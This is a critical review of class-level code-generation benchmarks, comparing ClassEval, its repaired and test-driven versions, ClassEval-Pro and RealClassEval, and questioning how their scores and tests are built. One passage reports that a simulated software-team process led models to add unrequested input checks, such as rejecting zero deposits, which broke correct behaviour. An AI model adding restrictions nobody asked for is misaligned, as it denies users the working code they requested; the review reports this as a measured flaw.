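Liang and colleagues completed the descriptions using the behaviour of the reference solutions and the tests. Some of that was necessary to make the tests fair. But a full list of labels and return values also gives the model details that a careful reader could have found in the examples, so part of any gain may come from easier tasks. The new tests, however, make the tasks harder to pass where they check code that the old ones missed.

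Running the old answers against the new tests would have helped to separate these effects. Liang and colleagues report only the combined result.

### Scores before and after

The study tested eight models, all but one with downloadable weights. Most date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The table gives the percentage of classes that passed all their hidden tests. In the first four columns of scores, the models saw no tests. The last column gives scores for the test-driven method described below, which Liang and colleagues ran only on the repaired version.

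| Model | Holistic, original | Holistic, repaired | Incremental, original | Incremental, repaired | Test-driven, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 36 | 45 | 19 | 29 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32 | 33 | 15 | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37 | 43 | 28 | 33 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 44 | 44 | 37 | 50 | 65 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 47 | 55 | 41 | 53 | 68 |
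| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 49 | 40 | 48 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 57 | 27 | 59 | 71 |

With holistic generation, the repairs raised the average by 8 points. Much of that came from Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 25% to 57%. The other seven models gained between 0 and 9 points, with an average of 4.7.

Liang and colleagues present Gemini's jump as a benefit of cleaning the benchmark, but they don't identify which repair caused it. Their method scores suggest that much of Gemini's code on the original benchmark never ran properly. Only 34% of its methods passed at least one test, compared with 82% to 93% for the other models. Of the Gemini methods that passed at least one test, 91% passed all of their tests, the highest share of any model. After the repairs, that share was about the same, at 90%, but far more of Gemini's methods passed at least one test.

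That pattern is much easier to explain by a mismatch between the format of Gemini's answers and what the test program expected than by vague descriptions, because one missing line at the top of a class can make every method in it fail. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* reports a similar case, in which 49 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 100 answers to a single plain prompt lacked the class definition that the tests needed. Haiku passed 21% of the classes and 37% of the methods, close to Gemini's 25% and 31%. It is only a guess that Gemini failed for the same reason, but its 32-point gain shouldn't be used to measure the effect of faulty descriptions and tests. The gain of about 5 points for the other models is a better estimate.

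In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 45% to 47% after the repairs, a smaller gain than one might expect from the same process study. That study included a manual inspection of every failed class. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3 failed 54 classes, and the inspection found 52 cases of misleading descriptions, faulty tests or contradictions between the two. If those faults had caused the failures, repairing them should have raised the score much more.

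The two results are compatible because a failed class could receive several labels. A class with a faulty test can also contain a real mistake by the model, in which case it still fails after the test is repaired. Liang and colleagues may also have missed some faults. Either way, a count of failures that involve a benchmark fault can greatly overstate how many would disappear without the fault.

### Why writing one method at a time improved more

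After the tests were repaired, incremental generation gained 13 points on average, and its gap to holistic generation shrank from 9.8 points to 4.9. Five models did about as well or better with incremental generation, including Qwen3-Coder 30B, which scored 50% with it and 44% with holistic generation. The other three still scored 10 to 17 points lower with incremental generation.

Liang and colleagues suggest that errors used to build up because a faulty description led a model to write a faulty method, which then caused errors in the next one. This may have happened, but compositional generation, where the model isn't shown its earlier methods, also gained 10 points. Without Gemini, the gains were 10 points for incremental and 8 for compositional generation, so errors passed from method to method can't explain most of the improvement. A simpler explanation is that a model writing a whole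 class can use one method's description to clarify another's. A prompt for a single method contains less context, so a fuller description helps more.

### Writing the helpers first

The test-driven method also builds a class one method at a time, but it changes the order and lets the model run tests. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the skeleton, lists which methods each method depends on, and proposes an order with helpers before the methods that call them.
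2. It writes the first method, with the description, the visible tests and the class so far in the prompt.
3. A program runs that method's visible tests. If any fail, the model diagnoses the cause, finds the lines responsible and writes a small correction. It gets up to three such repairs.
4. The model moves on to the next method. When the class is complete, the hidden tests decide whether it passes.

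For ArrangementCalculator, this means writing factorial() before count(), although the skeleton lists factorial() last. When the tests for count() run, factorial() has already been written and tested, so a failure is more likely to come from count() itself.

Ordering the methods helps only when one calls another. In the mixed-units Ledger, deposit() and balance() don't call each other, so either could come first. Liang and colleagues leave fields out of the ordering because the skeleton already supplies the constructor. The tests have to detect when methods use the same field to mean different things.

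To check the models' lists, Liang and colleagues compared them with the calls in the reference solutions, where 84 of the 412 methods call another method. They used three measures. Precision is the share of listed dependencies that are real, recall is the share of real dependencies that the model listed, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

gpt-oss-120B had the highest F1 of the eight models, at 94.5%, with a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 96.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the lowest F1, at 85.1%.

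These figures overstate how well the models identify dependencies. The averages appear to include the 328 methods that call no other, which have no dependencies to miss. For the 84 methods with dependencies, the models listed exactly the right ones between 48% and 83% of the time. Overall, their most common mistake was to list a dependency that doesn't exist. This does little harm, since it usually just delays a method the model could have written earlier.

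The proposed order put at least one method before its helper in 3 to 11 classes, depending on the model. All eight models made this mistake in the same three classes, apparently because the method names suggested a different order. In the vending machine class, the reference solution's add_item() calls restock_item(), but every model put add_item() first, which matches the natural order of adding a product and later restocking it. In a music player class, remove_song() calls stop(), and every model again put the caller first.

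As with ClassEval's DEP measure, an order like this counts as wrong only because of how the reference solution divides the work among its methods. A model that writes add_item() first can update the inventory directly instead of calling restock_item(). Liang and colleagues don't report whether classes with a wrong order failed more often. They also didn't test the approach with the skeleton's own order, so the benefit of writing helpers first is unknown.

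### How much the visible tests helped

The test-driven method beat each model's best result without tests by 12 to 26 points. gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 71%. Even Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 33% to 46%.

The comparison is between models that had tests and models that had none. A visible test gives the model exact inputs and outputs, so it also adds to the specification. For example, if deposit(5) must leave total at 500, a model can infer from the test that total is in cents, even without running it.

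The repair counts suggest that much of the gain came from reading the tests. gpt-oss-120B gained the most, 26 points, but repaired only 15 of its 412 methods, because the rest passed their visible tests at the first attempt. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B repaired 98 methods and gained half as much. Asking for a diagnosis before each correction also made little difference, as removing that step changed class success by between −4 and +2 points. Liang and colleagues did not run a fairer comparison, with the same visible tests in the holistic prompt. That would show whether working method by method adds anything once a model has the tests.

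Testing each method alone can also miss bugs in how methods work together. The Ledger whose withdraw() doesn't record the amount for undo() could pass every visible test, because only the hidden class-level tests call several methods in sequence.

Liang and colleagues blame most of the remaining failures on such conflicts, which they call a "composition gap". With the test-driven method, the larger models got about 90% of their methods right but at most 71% of their classes. However, the paper's own figures suggest a different explanation. DeepSeek-V3's reported method score of 90.82% corresponds to 465 out of 512, and 512 matches the 412 methods plus one set of class-level tests for each of the 100 classes. A separate breakdown implies that 371 of the methods were correct, which leaves 94 of the 100 sets of class-level tests passed. Only 68 classes passed everything, so at least 26 of the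 32 failing classes would have passed their class-level tests and failed only on individual methods.

If this reading is right, at least 26 of the 32 failed classes passed the tests that combine methods and failed a test aimed at a single method. The same calculation gives 93 to 98 passes for the other four models that scored 68% or more. Conflicts between methods would then explain few of the failures the benchmark detected. It may have missed other conflicts, since one set of sequences per class leaves most combinations untried. Some of the single-method failures may come from a faulty helper.

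### When the model writes its own tests

The visible tests in ClassEval-TDD came from people who had the reference solutions. Without such tests, a model has to write its own. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* tried this in 2025 on the unrepaired ClassEval, as part of a larger simulation of a software team.

The team followed the "waterfall" process, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. One model played all four roles, with a different prompt for each. A requirements engineer turned the task into a requirements document, an architect turned that into a design, and a developer wrote the class from the design. A tester wrote tests from the original task, and the developer then had up to three rounds to fix any failures. The team also tried removing one stage at a time, always keeping the coding stage. The table gives the percentage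 of classes that passed.

| Model | Single prompt | Full process | No requirements stage | No design stage | No testing stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 | 32 | 29 | 31 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21 | 22 | 24 | 29 | 17 |

GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 each scored 14 points lower with the full process. The paper's headline falls of 37.8% and 39.8% look larger because they are relative changes averaged over the four versions of the process.

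This study and the one by Liang and colleagues both let a model test its code and correct it up to three times, with opposite results. One obvious difference is where the tests came from. A model that has misread the task can write a test that confirms the misreading. But the tester can't be the main cause of the fall, because removing it left GPT-4o mini's score almost unchanged and cut DeepSeek-V3's to 19%.

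The handovers may have done more damage. The developer worked from a design based on a rewritten version of the task, and an exact error message or output format can easily get lost that way. Yet removing the requirements or design stage didn't restore the scores either, so no single stage explains the fall. Each version gave only one answer per class, at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, so differences of two or three points between versions mean little.

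The process also led the models to add needless input checks. GPT-4o mini's classes had no cases of this with the single prompt and nine with the full process. A deposit() method that rejects zero might be sensible in a real bank, but it fails a test that deposits zero and expects the balance to stay the same.

Among the answers that defined the class, Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate fell from 41% (21 of 51) with a single prompt to 22% (22 of 98) with the full process, much as the other two models' rates did. Its overall rate barely changed, from 21% to 22%, because the full process also reduced the number of answers without a class definition from 49 to two.

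## ClassEval-Pro: longer classes written and tested by models

ClassEval took 500 person-hours to build, and its solutions have been public since 2023. In *ClassEval-Pro*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems by using newer code and having language models do most of the work. (This is a different Chen from the one behind HumanEval.) The benchmark was released in April 2026 and has 300 Python classes, which are on average more than twice as long as ClassEval's. Language models wrote the tests and reference solutions, so a model's score depends partly on the quality of those tests and solutions.

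### How models built the tasks

The pipeline starts with code from GitHub and turns it into tasks in five steps:

1. A program searched for Python repositories created since 1 January 2025 and extracted 1,114 classes from 206 of them. It kept the 383 that had at least five methods and 40 to 800 lines, needed only Python's standard library, and passed some basic checks for completeness.
2. A model merged these classes into larger ones. In the final benchmark, 67 tasks combine classes from one domain, such as a linked list and a stack. The other 233 combine domains, such as a database query builder and a player's inventory in a game.
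3. A model wrote tests for each merged skeleton. Three other models judged how well the tests matched the skeleton, and the task survived if at least two gave full marks.
4. Another model received the skeleton and the tests and wrote the reference solution. The task survived only if the solution passed every test and the tests executed at least 90% of its lines.
5. Human experts checked that the descriptions were accurate and unambiguous. Chen and colleagues don't report how many people did this or how many tasks they rejected.

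The January 2025 cut-off is meant to keep the code out of the models' training data. It helps, but a repository created in 2025 can contain much older code, and every model has been trained on linked lists. The merging probably protects better, because the combined class didn't exist before. It also makes the tasks less realistic, since a programmer would normally keep a query builder and a player's inventory in separate classes.

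### Longer classes, similar scores

The average class in ClassEval-Pro has about 118 lines and 9.3 methods, against 45.7 lines and 5.0 methods in ClassEval (whose method count seems to include constructors). The average dependency depth is 3.0, against 1.8. Depth is roughly the number of layers of methods that rely on each other. For example, a Ledger class whose deposit() calls to_cents() has two layers. A few ClassEval-Pro classes have seven.

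Merging across domains deepened the dependencies only slightly, from an average of 2.85 layers in same-domain classes to 3.01 in cross-domain ones. Chen and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two groups, so it is unclear whether mixing domains makes a task harder.

The ClassEval-Pro paper concludes that its benchmark as a whole is harder than ClassEval, but it bases this on the benchmark's structure and not on running the same models on both. Results from Liang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They tested Qwen3-Coder 480B, apparently the same model as the Qwen3-480B tested on ClassEval-Pro. When it wrote each class in one go, it completed 47% of the original ClassEval classes and 55% of the repaired ones. On ClassEval-Pro, where the classes are two and a half times as long, it completed 45.6%, a surprisingly small fall.

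The pipeline's task selection may explain this. A task entered the benchmark only if a model had already written a solution that passed the tests. That rule removes impossible tasks, but probably also many of the hardest ones.

### Two new ways to order the work

The study used ClassEval's three strategies (holistic, incremental and compositional generation) and added two more, bottom-up and top-down generation. The two new strategies start by sorting the methods into levels based on which methods call each other and which share fields. Bottom-up generation then writes the lowest level first, and top-down generation writes the highest level first.

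For the Ledger, bottom-up generation would produce to_cents() first and then a deposit() that fits it. Top-down generation would produce deposit() first, and how deposit() uses to_cents() would determine what to_cents() has to return. Either order can work, as long as the second method is consistent with the choices made in the first.

The table shows the percentage of classes that passed all their tests, averaged over five attempts at each class. All five models are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

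| Model | Holistic | Incremental | Compositional | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6 | 37.9 | 13.5 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 45.4 | 1.3 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 38.3 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 | 37.3 |

With holistic generation, the top three models are within one point of each other, which is less than three classes out of 300. GPT-5.1 scores far lower, below even Qwen3-30B, a small model that uses only 3.3 billion parameters at a time. Chen and colleagues take the 17.7-point spread as a sign that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

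Only 70.0% of GPT-5.1's methods passed at least one test, compared with 88% to 93% for the other models. Of the methods that passed at least one, 88% passed all their tests, about the same as the other models' 89% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the original ClassEval show the same pattern, which points to missing or unusable code more than to weak programming.

### Does it help to write the helpers first?

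Liang and colleagues had models write helpers first but never compared this with following the skeleton's order. ClassEval-Pro allows that comparison, at least for models that see no tests, because its incremental generation follows the skeleton's order. Bottom-up generation beat incremental generation by 4.8 points on average.

Top-down generation, which writes the helpers last, beat it by 6.6 points, so the order can't be the main reason for the gain. Both strategies analyze dependencies across the whole class before the model writes any of it, and that may be what helps. It is also unclear where the dependency information comes from. A list of which methods call which normally comes from finished code, and if it came from the reference solution, both strategies gave the models a hint about how to divide the work.

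Neither top-down nor bottom-up generation has a clear advantage over writing the class in one go (holistic generation). The five models average 41% with holistic generation, 42% with top-down and 40% with bottom-up. Chen and colleagues report that structured approaches improve weaker models by up to 9.4 points, but the 9.4 points is GPT-5.1's gain from bottom-up generation. The other model with a low holistic score, Qwen3-30B, did slightly worse with bottom-up generation and 5.2 points worse with top-down.

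The method-level results also make GPT-5.1's gain look less like better planning. The share of its methods that passed at least one test rose from 70.0% to 80.4%, so much of the improvement came from code that had previously failed every test.

Kimi-K2, by contrast, lost 13.6 points with bottom-up generation. Given five attempts at each class, however, it solved 54.0% of them at least once, close to the 56.0% it reached with holistic generation. If the order itself had been the problem, the same classes should have failed on every attempt. It seems more likely that some attempts failed partway through, which is a risk of any strategy with many steps.

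### Why compositional generation collapsed

Every model did badly with compositional generation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 44.7% to 1.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of shared context.

This strategy is harder for the model in ClassEval-Pro than in ClassEval. ClassEval's skeleton supplied the imports and the constructor, so separately written methods could use the same fields. In ClassEval-Pro, the model writes the imports, the class definition and the methods in separate requests. If it names a field `_session_id` in one request, the next request doesn't include that name, and the model may write `session_id` instead.

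That explains why all the models' scores fell, but not why Gemini's fell so much more than the others'. Guessing a field name is no harder for Gemini than for Kimi-K2, which still completed 21.7% of the classes. Weak coding skill is also an unlikely cause, because Gemini got 77.1% of the methods right with incremental generation and 8.0% with compositional generation, from the same task descriptions.

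Assembly could account for the difference. A program has to join pieces that must each be in a particular form. If a model wraps every method in its own copy of the class, or indents it differently, the joined file may fail to load, or a method may end up outside the class. An average task has about eleven pieces, so if each piece had a one-in-seven chance of stopping the file from loading, only about 18% of the classes would load.

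Files that don't load can't explain all of Gemini's failures, though. With compositional generation, 19.2% of its methods passed at least one test, but only 1.8% of its classes reached the benchmark's standard for partial success, which seems to require every method to pass at least one. The working methods were therefore mostly in classes that also contained broken ones. Either misplaced methods or missing fields would produce that pattern. The error messages from these runs would show which it was, but the published error analysis took its compositional failures from Kimi-K2, the best model for that strategy.

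### Two failures up close

Chen and colleagues print six failures, and two of them show how differently a "dependency" can go wrong. One comes from compositional generation and looks like this in simplified form:

```python
def __init__(self, session_id):
    self._session_id = session_id

def describe(self):
    return self.session_id
```

The constructor stores the value under one name and the method looks for it under another, so Python raises an AttributeError. As in the mixed-units Ledger, each piece would work if the other matched it, but here the fault is easy to find because the class crashes as soon as a test calls the method. A model writing the whole class at once would have had the constructor in its context, so the failure is partly due to the strategy.

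The other failure involves a method called base_select(), which belongs to a class that builds database queries. It should take two optional arguments and read the name of the current table from a field. The model added the table as a required argument:

```python
# required
def base_select(self, fields=None, condition=None):

# generated, in effect
def base_select(self, table, fields=None, condition=None):
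```

Calling base_select() now gives an error about a missing argument. Required arguments normally come before optional ones in Python, so base_select(["name"]) would treat the list of fields as the table, which may be more confusing.

The body of the method was reasonable, but the model changed the arguments it was given, which broke the code that called the method. It could have avoided this mistake by keeping those arguments, without any information about the calling code. A model can make the same mistake with a standalone function.

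### What the 500 failures show about coordination

Three annotators sorted 500 failed classes, 100 for each strategy, by the most direct cause of the failure:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: the code runs but does the wrong thing | 281 | 56.2% |
| Dependency: a field, method or library is missing or misused | 190 | 38.0% |
| Integration: methods that look right separately don't work together | 13 | 2.6% |
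| Other, mainly behaviour nobody asked for | 13 | 2.6% |
| Syntax, including unresolved names | 3 | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that coordination between methods is the main bottleneck, but the numbers don't support this very well. Integration, the category closest to coordination, has 13 cases. Adding every dependency error brings the total to 40.6%, but that includes cases like a missing import of the standard library module `os`, one of the six published examples. Most failures are logic errors, and the two published ones are each confined to a single method. In one, the generated code didn't handle an offline user. In the other, it raised a ValueError where the tests expected a KeyError.

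Some logic errors may still come from another method, since each failure got only one label in the final count. The gap between correct methods (84.2% for Qwen3-480B) and correct classes (45.6%) doesn't show whether they do, because strict scoring alone would produce a gap.

The sample includes only classes in which at least one method worked. A class with a real syntax error can't load, so it passes no tests and is excluded, which largely explains the low share of syntax errors. Classes with a broken constructor, a serious dependency error, are excluded for the same reason. The sample also covers only the best model for each strategy. Judging by class scores, those models were Qwen3-480B, Gemini and Kimi-K2, so the sample contains no failures from GPT-5.1, which had the most.

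Gemini had the best class score with both incremental and top-down generation. Dependency errors made up 53% of the sampled failures with incremental generation and at most 28% with top-down, but Gemini's class success rate rose only from 45.4% to 48.4%. If dependency errors had been Gemini's main obstacle, a drop that large should have raised the success rate more. Perhaps many of the classes also had a logic error, which was recorded as the cause once the dependency error was gone.

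Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tested coordination more directly in *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation*. They used two small diffusion models, which fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. They trained the models to begin with a "contract", a list of the program's pieces and the names each one defines and uses. The models then wrote all the pieces in parallel. A contract that lists `_session_id` should prevent the mismatch described above.

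With the contracts, Dream-Coder 7B passed 31.9% of the individual groups of tests on ClassEval-Pro, compared with 19.6% after ordinary training on the same programs. But it completed only 3.7% of the classes, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training and 3.3% before any extra training. Agreeing on names was evidently far from enough to get whole classes right. Stronger models might benefit more, because the models tested here are weak and most of the classes were longer than anything in their extra training. These models also seem to be the only ones with published ClassEval-Pro scores since the original five.

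### When models write the tests and the answers

Suppose the skeleton for a Ledger class doesn't mention what happens when someone withdraws more than the balance. The model that writes the tests might include one that expects a ValueError. The model that writes the reference solution gets that test as input, and its code raises a ValueError. The solution passes, coverage is high, and the task enters the benchmark. A model being evaluated then fails the whole class if its code allows the overdraft or returns False, even though the skeleton didn't rule out either behavior.

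The automatic checks might all miss this. The reference solution shows that the tests can be passed, but its author could see them. ClassEval has the same weakness, because its solution writers could also see the tests, but in ClassEval-Pro the final human check is the only point at which a person might notice it.

Models do invent such rules. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, asked a model to write tests for small functions, including tests with unusual inputs. One function turns a positive number into a spreadsheet column name. The specification didn't cover zero, and the reference solution returned an empty string for it, but in all three runs the model wrote a test that expected an error. Across three such tasks, only 3 of 36 expected values were wrong, but the tests rejected correct code 33% of the time. When the model had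 the full rules as a checklist, all 37 expected values were right and the tests rejected no correct code.

Chen and colleagues told their test writer to follow the skeleton strictly, which is closer to the checklist. How well this works depends on how complete the skeletons are. Shao and colleagues describe their specifications as prose only, with up to 27 methods in a class. That leaves more room for guessing than ClassEval's ready-made constructors did. The KeyError failure could be an example. A ValueError is a sensible response to an unknown option, so rejecting it is fair only if the description asks for a KeyError.

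Tests can also depend on how the reference solution is implemented. Shao and colleagues note that some tests replace Python's built-in functions with stand-ins. If a test replaces the function that opens files, for instance, a correct class that reads the file another way may fail.

Writing the tests before the solution avoids one known problem. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models detect fewer faults when they write tests after seeing faulty code, because the tests tend to repeat the fault. In ClassEval-Pro, however, a mistake in the tests can influence the reference solution.

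Coverage does little to catch wrong expected values, because a line counts as covered whatever result the test expects. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 model-written tests and found that tests with wrong expected values can still add to coverage, and that the models concentrated on normal inputs and often left errors and unusual values unchecked. Such tests let faulty classes pass. A 90% coverage threshold adds to the risk, because it can leave about a dozen lines of a 118-line class untested, which could include a good deal of error handling.

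The three judges are a partial safeguard. If each judge independently missed a bad test suite 20% of the time, two or more would miss it about 10% of the time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 20%, the same as with one judge.

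Shared habits can also favour some of the models being tested. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and compared each model's score with the group average. On average, a model's relative score was higher on its own benchmark than on a human-written one, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. A model that matched the group average on the human-written mathematics benchmark would therefore score about 10% above average on its own. Most of the advantage came from wrong answers in the answer key, which the model repeated when it took the test.

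Nobody seems to have measured this effect for classes, but it could easily occur there too. A model that writes tests checking for a ValueError will probably also raise one in its own code, and closely related models may do the same. Chen and colleagues used more than one model to build the benchmark, which should reduce the advantage. However, they don't name the models, so readers can't check whether any of the five tested models is related to one that wrote or judged the benchmark. Half a point separates Qwen3-480B and Kimi-K2, so even a slight advantage could decide which model comes first.

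## RealClassEval: classes taken from real projects

ClassEval and ClassEval-Pro consist of classes that people or models put together for testing. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, 2025) built RealClassEval from 400 Python classes in open-source GitHub projects and asked seven models to write them again. The models passed about 84 to 89% of the tests on ClassEval but only 25 to 34% on the real classes. The paper attributes this gap mainly to a weak grasp of object-oriented code. But the models also had less information about the real classes, and the tests were of a different kind.

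### What real classes look like

Half the classes come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code that many developers have used to train code models. The other half come from repositories created after 31 March 2025, too late to be in the training data of the seven models. Rahman and colleagues kept only established projects with a software licence, left out classes that were complicated to run, and drew 200 classes at random from each group.

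*OpenClassGen*, a larger dataset from the same researchers, contains 324,843 real classes from 2,970 Python projects. The median class has one method and 15 lines of code, and 28% have no methods. The classes invented for ClassEval average about four methods and 45.7 lines. The real classes also have patchier documentation. Only 20% describe the class and every method, 44% describe some of these, and 36% have no descriptions.

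RealClassEval's sample may not match these figures exactly, because its classes went through extra filters. *OpenClassGen* reports that the 400 classes come from only 12 projects, so they may be less varied than their number suggests.

### What the prompt left out

The models wrote each class in one go (holistic generation). The prompt contained a short instruction and a skeleton, which a program had made by deleting every method body.

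That includes the constructor's body, which ClassEval's skeletons supply in full. For the Ledger class, the model's input would show that deposit() and balance() exist, but not that the class has a field called total or that this field holds cents.

The prompt also contained no code from the surrounding project. Rahman and colleagues show one of the classes, SubdomainMiddleware, which works out the subdomain of a web request (such as "shop" in shop.example.com). Its get_domain_for_request() method has a single line, which calls get_domain(), a function from outside the class. The skeleton says the method returns the domain but doesn't mention get_domain(). A programmer on the project could look the function up, but the model has to either call a function that isn't in the prompt or find the domain some other way, perhaps from the request itself.

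### Tests that record what the original class did

Rahman and colleagues didn't know the 400 classes well enough to write tests by hand, so they used Pynguin, a program that generates tests for Python code. It works in two stages:

1. **Search.** Pynguin runs short sequences of calls on the original code, keeps those that reach new branches, and varies them to reach more. Its search algorithm, DynaMOSA, treats each branch as a separate goal. It turns to a branch nested inside another only once it has reached the outer one.
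2. **Recording.** Pynguin observes what the original code does during these calls and turns the observations into checks. According to Pynguin's *Generating Assertions*, a page of the tool's manual, it can check returned values and an object's public fields. For more complicated objects, it checks the type. It then runs every test again and drops any check that no longer holds.

The description of the class plays almost no part in this. Lukasczyk, Kroiß and Fraser (2023), who develop Pynguin, call the recorded checks "regression assertions". Such checks are useful for noticing when a change to a program alters its behaviour, where it makes sense to treat the old behaviour as correct. They are less reliable for judging new code written from a description, because the old class also does things the description doesn't ask for.

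For the Ledger, a recorded test might look like this:

```python
def test_case_0():
    ledger_0 = module_0.Ledger()
    ledger_0.deposit(5)
    assert ledger_0.total == 500
```

Suppose a model writes a Ledger that does everything the skeleton asks for but calls the field cents. After deposit(5), balance() correctly returns 5, but the test still fails with an AttributeError because the object has no field called total. The all-dollars Ledger also does everything the skeleton asks for, and it fails with an AssertionError.

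Pynguin also records crashes. The original deposit() crashes on deposit(None), because Python can't multiply None by 100. The resulting test requires a crash, so it fails a deposit() that sensibly ignores None but accepts one that crashes for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelt field name.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that the generated tests mainly check whether code runs without exceptions and may not check whether its results are correct. So the tests can accept faulty classes as well as reject good ones.

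### Counting tests or counting classes

The ClassEval scores that Rahman and colleagues report look far too high at first. No model in their study scored below 83%, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. In the ClassEval-TDD study, Liang and colleagues found that the same two models completed 45% and 37% of the original ClassEval classes in one go.

The explanation is that Liang and colleagues reported class success, while Rahman and colleagues reported the test pass rate. Suppose a model writes four classes with ten tests each:

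| Class | Tests passed | Fully correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| B | 9 of 10 | No |
| C | 9 of 10 | No |
| D | 8 of 10 | No |

The model passes 36 of the 40 tests, so its test pass rate is 90%. It gets one class in four fully correct, so its class success rate is 25%.

The share of tests a model passes doesn't determine the share of classes it completes, because that also depends on how the failures are spread across classes. If every ClassEval class had 22 tests and a model had an independent 86% chance of passing each one, it would complete only about 4% of the classes. The actual share is roughly ten times as high because failures cluster, with some classes failing many tests and others failing none.

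The choice of measure also affects how large the gap between invented and real classes can look. Qwen2.5-Coder's test pass rate was more than 50 points lower on the real classes. Its class success rate could fall by at most 37 points, because it was only 37% on ClassEval. Rahman and colleagues don't report class success for the real classes.

The test pass rate depends on how the results are averaged. The main figures appear to pool all the tests, so a class with forty tests counts ten times as much as a class with four. The gap in Qwen's pass rate between ClassEval and the newer real classes is 54 points when the tests are pooled, but 44 points when every class counts equally.

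### Did it help to have seen the code?

When every class counts equally, six of the seven models did slightly better on the newer classes than on the older ones. The only statistically significant difference was for GPT-OSS, which scored 9 points higher on the newer classes. Models that relied on memory should have done better on the older classes, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't explain the results on real code.

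That is probably right, but the comparison could miss a moderate effect. The older classes might be harder than the newer ones, which would hide any benefit from having seen them. The estimates are also imprecise. Codestral did 4.6 points better on the older classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 14 points better. Rahman and colleagues also only assume that the models trained on CodeSearchNet. Even if they did, that dataset pairs comments with code and may have taught them little about whole classes.

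Memory could still have raised the ClassEval scores, which a comparison of old and new real classes can't rule out.

### Fuller descriptions and similar examples

Rahman and colleagues also varied the amount of documentation in the skeletons. Full descriptions raised the test pass rate by 0.2 to 2.7 points compared with partial ones, and by 0.4 to 3.1 points compared with none. Only two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant. Removing every description left the pass rate unchanged in 2,267 of 2,615 cases (87%).

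The paper concludes that documentation makes little difference to most models. One possible reason is that method names convey a lot, so a model may often manage without descriptions. But descriptions would probably matter more if the tests mainly checked what they ask for. Another possible reason is that even a full description rarely contains what the model needs to pass, such as the name of a field or the existence of get_domain().

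In another experiment, the prompt for each newer class included the complete code of the two most similar classes from the older group. With partial descriptions, five of the seven models improved by a statistically significant 4.2 to 6.9 points, while GPT-5 lost 0.6 points. The average gain was 4.3 points with partial descriptions, 3.6 with none and 1.6 with full ones.

The examples came from other projects, so they could show a model how similar classes usually work, but not which functions the class's own project provides. The study never gave the models the project code that their classes had to work with, so this result is not evidence that surrounding code helps only a little.

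### Wrong answers and crashes

The models failed in very different ways on the two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of failures that each error accounts for.

| Error | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError (a check fails) | 71.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| AttributeError (a field or method is missing) | 2.1 | 49.4 | 45.7 |
| TypeError (a wrong type or number of inputs) | 2.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
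| NameError (a name is undefined) | 14.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Other | 9.3 | 23.0 | 12.7 |

The code usually ran but gave a wrong answer on ClassEval, whereas on the real classes it usually crashed before its answer could be checked. Rahman and colleagues see this as evidence that models struggle with object structure and types.

Some of the crashes probably come from such mistakes. But the working Ledger with a field called cents also produces an AttributeError, and so would any class whose test reads a field that the skeleton never named. The published counts don't separate these cases from real mistakes.

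The paper's explanation for why NameErrors were rare is also doubtful. It suggests that surrounding project code helped the models get names right, but the models didn't see any of that code. A better explanation may be the way the test program combined the generated classes with other code.

### Models, missing information or tests?

Rahman and colleagues checked whether the real classes were simply longer or more complex. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the pass rate from the dataset, the number of tests, and the generated code's length, number of methods, complexity and links to other classes.

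The dataset had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of −1.06. Length had a coefficient of −0.002 per line, so 100 extra lines would contribute only −0.2. Size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, which fits the finding that most real classes are small.

But "dataset" in this analysis stands for everything else that differs between ClassEval and RealClassEval, including the deleted constructors, the missing project code and the recorded tests, and the regression can't separate their effects. The analysis also measures the model's code instead of the original class. If a model writes five lines for a class that needs fifty, the analysis treats it as a short, simple class.

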